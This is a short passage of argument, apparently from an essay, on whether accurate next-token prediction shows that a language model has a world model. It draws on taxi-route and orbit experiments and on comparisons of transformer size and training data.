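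Patel is right to separate what a network contains from how it learned it. But the taxi and orbit experiments show that a network can predict its training data almost perfectly without learning the structure behind it, so accurate prediction doesn't establish that a language model has a world model. A defender of Patel's view could answer that the internet is much more varied than a collection of shortest routes, and that the transformer trained on varied routes did best. That transformer was also larger than the one trained on shortest routes, and was trained on about 30 times as many routes. But network size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the transformer trained on routes with traffic was as large as the best one and coped with detours no better than the smallest.
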